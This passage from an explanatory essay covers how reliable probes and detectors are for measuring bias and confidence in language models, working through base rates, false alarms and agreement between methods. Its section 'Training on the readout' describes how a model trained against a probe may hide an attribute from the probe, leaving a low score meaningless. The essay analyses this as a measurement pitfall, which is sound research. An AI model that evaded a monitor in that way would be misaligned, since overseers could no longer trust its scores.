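The detector catches most of the biased decisions, but only 45 of the 140 decisions it flags (32%) are biased, because unbiased decisions outnumber biased ones 19 to 1. A flag is therefore a reason to examine a decision more closely, but it is far too weak to establish that the decision was discriminatory.

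Detecting wrong answers is easier because they are more common. If a clinician's model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, a detector with the same accuracy flags 270 wrong answers and 70 right ones, so 79% of its flags are correct.

An employer might not need to know which decisions are biased, only how many. If $f$ is the share of flagged decisions, and the detector flags 90% of biased decisions and 10% of the others, the share that is biased is

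$$\frac{f - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10}$$

With 140 flags this gives 0.04/0.80 = 5%, which is correct. But the formula is sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the rate among this employer's applicants is 12%, the detector flags 159 decisions, and the formula, which still assumes 10%, gives 7.4% instead of 5%. Error rates measured on one group of applicants may not hold for another, just as confidence probes often lose accuracy on unfamiliar questions. The employer would have to measure the error rates again, using matched résumés.

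### Training on the readout

A developer might train a model to lower its bias score. The training would reward any change that lowers the score, whether the model stops relying on gender or starts representing gender in a form the probe can't read. If the second takes a smaller change to the model, training may well produce it first, and a low score would then no longer be evidence that the model has stopped relying on gender.

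In an early example, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues trained word embeddings with a term that discouraged neutral words from having any component along the gender direction. By that measure, the training greatly reduced the bias. But Gonen and Goldberg's classifier could still recover the words' original gender associations with 96.5% accuracy, only about 2 points lower than for ordinary embeddings.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports a similar pattern in current image models. The researchers used an edit that guarantees a linear probe an AUROC of 0.5, or chance level, on the images used to fit it. A more flexible classifier could still recover the attribute from new images, and by the study's main measure, more than 90% of the recoverable information remained in every model. Because the edit guaranteed the probe's score, that score was not evidence of how much information remained.

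In both cases, the target was a linear measure of fixed embeddings. A language model in training can change its representations at every layer, which should give it more ways to pass a probe. These results don't show how often this would happen. A cautious developer would keep at least one measure out of training. Decisions on new matched résumés are a good candidate, as long as the developer also checks the overall interview rate.

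### What agreement and prediction can establish

Readouts are still useful, since no method provides perfect ground truth. Answer keys contain errors, and the results of matched-résumé tests depend on which cues a researcher changes. The best argument for using readouts is that methods with different weaknesses sometimes agree, and that a readout can predict outcomes that weren't used to fit it. If a probe, a causal edit and a behavioural test all support the same conclusion, separate errors are unlikely to explain all three results.

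Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they make the same mistakes. Suppose the employer runs a second detector, also right 90% of the time, and acts only when both flag a decision. If their errors are independent, both will flag about 40.5 biased decisions and 9.5 unbiased ones, and the share of correct flags rises from 32% to 81%. If the second detector was trained on the same labels and repeats the first one's errors, the share stays at 32%.

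This defence largely works for confidence, because every scored question provides an outcome and researchers can set aside thousands of questions for testing. Forecasts are especially good evidence because later events settle them, which avoids most disputes about the correct answers. Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting probe passed this kind of test, with a calibration error less than half that of the model's stated confidence. Causal experiments on Gemma add support, since editing the places where probes could read confidence often changed the model's ratings or its decisions to abstain.

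These methods can all be wrong in the same way, because a firm false belief, such as the one about drug A, can raise a model's stated confidence, the agreement among its samples and a probe's estimate at the same time. Only checking the model's answer against the actual outcome, or against a correct and current answer key, can reveal the error.

Internal and behavioural measures of bias agree to some extent. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared the pretrained Olmo 3 with the version trained as an assistant and measured, layer by layer, how the training had shifted the model's hiring preference. By the last layer, the preference had shifted towards marginalised racial groups (0.440) and women (0.267) but slightly away from disabled candidates (−0.083). The model's decisions showed the same asymmetry. However, the internal measure tracks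 an effect on the decision, and in the last layer that effect is probably close to the decision itself, so part of the agreement results from how the measure is defined.

Measures of stereotyped associations are further removed from decisions, and the evidence is mixed on whether they predict biased ones. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a comparison of hundreds of trained models in which internal bias scores did not reliably correlate with bias in applications. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) points out that much of the early negative evidence comes from word embeddings and tasks unlike today's uses. Some later studies found stronger links when people prompted a model instead of fine-tuning it, or had it write summaries. The strength of the link seems to depend on the task, so an association score can't replace a test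 of the decisions an employer makes.

Karvonen and Marks's edit is better evidence for trusting internal readouts. They took their directions from synthetic texts, and the edit reduced gaps in decisions about real résumés, including when a college affiliation was the only signal of race. The directions therefore generalised beyond the data that produced them. But this result concerns average gaps between groups, and it doesn't show that a readout could identify the particular applicants whose names had changed the outcome.

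To validate a detector for individual decisions, an employer would have to rerun each test application under another name. The rerun already shows the decision under the other name, so the detector mainly saves computation. In the example with 1,000 decisions, rerunning only the flagged applications would take 140 extra runs instead of 1,000, but would miss 5 of the 50 biased decisions.
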